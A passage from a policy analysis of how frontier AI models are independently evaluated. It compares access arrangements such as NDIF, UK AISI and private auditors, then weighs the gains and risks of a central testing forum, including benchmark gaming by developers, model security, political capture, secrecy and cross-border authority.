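| NDIF | Researchers, for open models only | The researcher | Mainly the US government | Researchers' papers |
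| UK AISI | Its staff and partners | The institute | The UK government | Some research and results |
| The US centre | Its staff and other agencies' experts | The centre | The US government | No new research since it stopped publishing |
| The White House framework | Federal agencies | Security agencies | The US government | The order, but not the framework |
| Private auditors | Accredited auditors | The auditor | Usually the developer | A summary or redacted report |

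The designs that let researchers choose the tests either have not been built or cover only open models. The bodies that get early access to closed models choose their own tests, mostly on national security. A researcher with a question about medicines would benefit most from a review board or an intermediary. A government institute could run her test but is not required to.

### What centralizing would gain

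The case for a central forum is that it would share costs, produce comparable results, give poorer institutions access and keep sensitive models in one secure place.

Cost is the most convincing of these. Every evaluation needs a contract, security checks and secure computers, and a cyber evaluation also needs a realistic network to attack. A forum can set these up once and reuse them. In February 2025 the US institute authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could test a model once and, if they chose, share the results with safety institutes around the world. Testing once saves money, but optional sharing weakens the evidence because a developer can share good results and withhold bad ones. Scale AI also sells services to the industry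 whose models it would evaluate.

To produce comparable results, a central forum for testing models would have to set the conditions of access as well as the tests. Suppose one developer submits a model without safeguards and it completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, while another leaves its safeguards on and its model completes 10. The second model may be less capable, or its filters may have blocked the tasks. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, which implies that some didn't. Setting the conditions of access is much easier if the forum has some authority over developers.

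Using the same tests for everyone also gives developers a reason to train for them. A forum can keep its questions secret, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US standards agency will grade models on exclusive data. But a developer that hosts its own model can read the questions in its logs. If a forum has 1,000 questions, uses 100 per evaluation and retires them afterwards, it will run out after ten evaluations. At that rate, CAISI's 40 evaluations would have used up 4,000 questions. Secure enclaves could let a forum reuse its questions, but without them it is expensive to keep results comparable over time.

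NDIF is good evidence for the third claim, since it lets small groups run experiments on models they couldn't afford to host. DEF CON also let in people with no institutional affiliation. But central access helps poorer institutions only if they can meet the entry rules. A forum that required security clearance or a record of work with developers would mostly help groups that already had access.

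Testing models at a central site improves security only if the site is better protected than the evaluators it replaces. Suppose ten developers each send a model to a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 1% chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 10%, and on average 0.1 models are stolen. If all ten models go to one site with the same 1% chance, a theft is about a tenth as likely, but the thief gets all ten models, so the average is still 0.1. The central site would also need better protection because attackers would try harder to get in. A forum can avoid the problem by leaving the weights with the developers and pooling only permission to test them.

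### Capture, secrecy and borders

Whoever controls a central forum can influence what the public learns from it, and developers might gain that control by supplying its staff, money or models. The Decoder article *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. It suggests that OpenAI has genuine safety concerns, but also that such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. These concerns are a reason to keep tests affordable for small developers and to let people without commercial interests choose the thresholds, not a reason to oppose testing.

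Governments can also capture a forum, and recent American evidence points more to this kind of capture. The dismissal of Burns, the end of publication and the reported White House oversight all involved the executive branch. A fixed term for the director, a budget set by law and a duty to publish would make such interference harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes spreading the work among private auditors, which would reduce the danger, though the auditors would be more exposed to pressure from developers.

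The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them financially independent of developers, but they depend on the government and already work for the agencies whose judgments they would check. They might catch a technical error in a benchmark, but they seem less likely to resist political pressure.

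Some secrecy is necessary, since a published cyber benchmark could help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the benchmarks classified but publish the criteria for choosing which models to review, perhaps based on computing power or capability. A developer could then try to stay just below the threshold for review, so officials would have to update it. Publishing the criteria, the list of models tested and a broad conclusion for each would reveal little that an attacker could use, so there is no good security reason to keep the whole framework secret.

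Relying on a single forum also means that any flaw its methods miss goes undetected. Suppose three auditors each have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their methods are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5%, which is better than a single forum with an 80% chance. If all three use the same tests, the chance could be as low as 50%. Common standards for access and reporting therefore do less harm than a common list of tests. Another danger of relying on one body is that it may stop publishing. When the US centre did so, outsiders lost its evidence on five developers at once, whereas the loss of one private auditor would have left others to report.

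Finally, no government's forum has authority beyond its borders. Governments can choose to share the work, as the British and American institutes did when they published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. But Conner says it is an open question whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, which it has no legal power to demand. The EU's AI Office would still have the power to test models offered in Europe, but a developer could respond by releasing a model there later or not at all.
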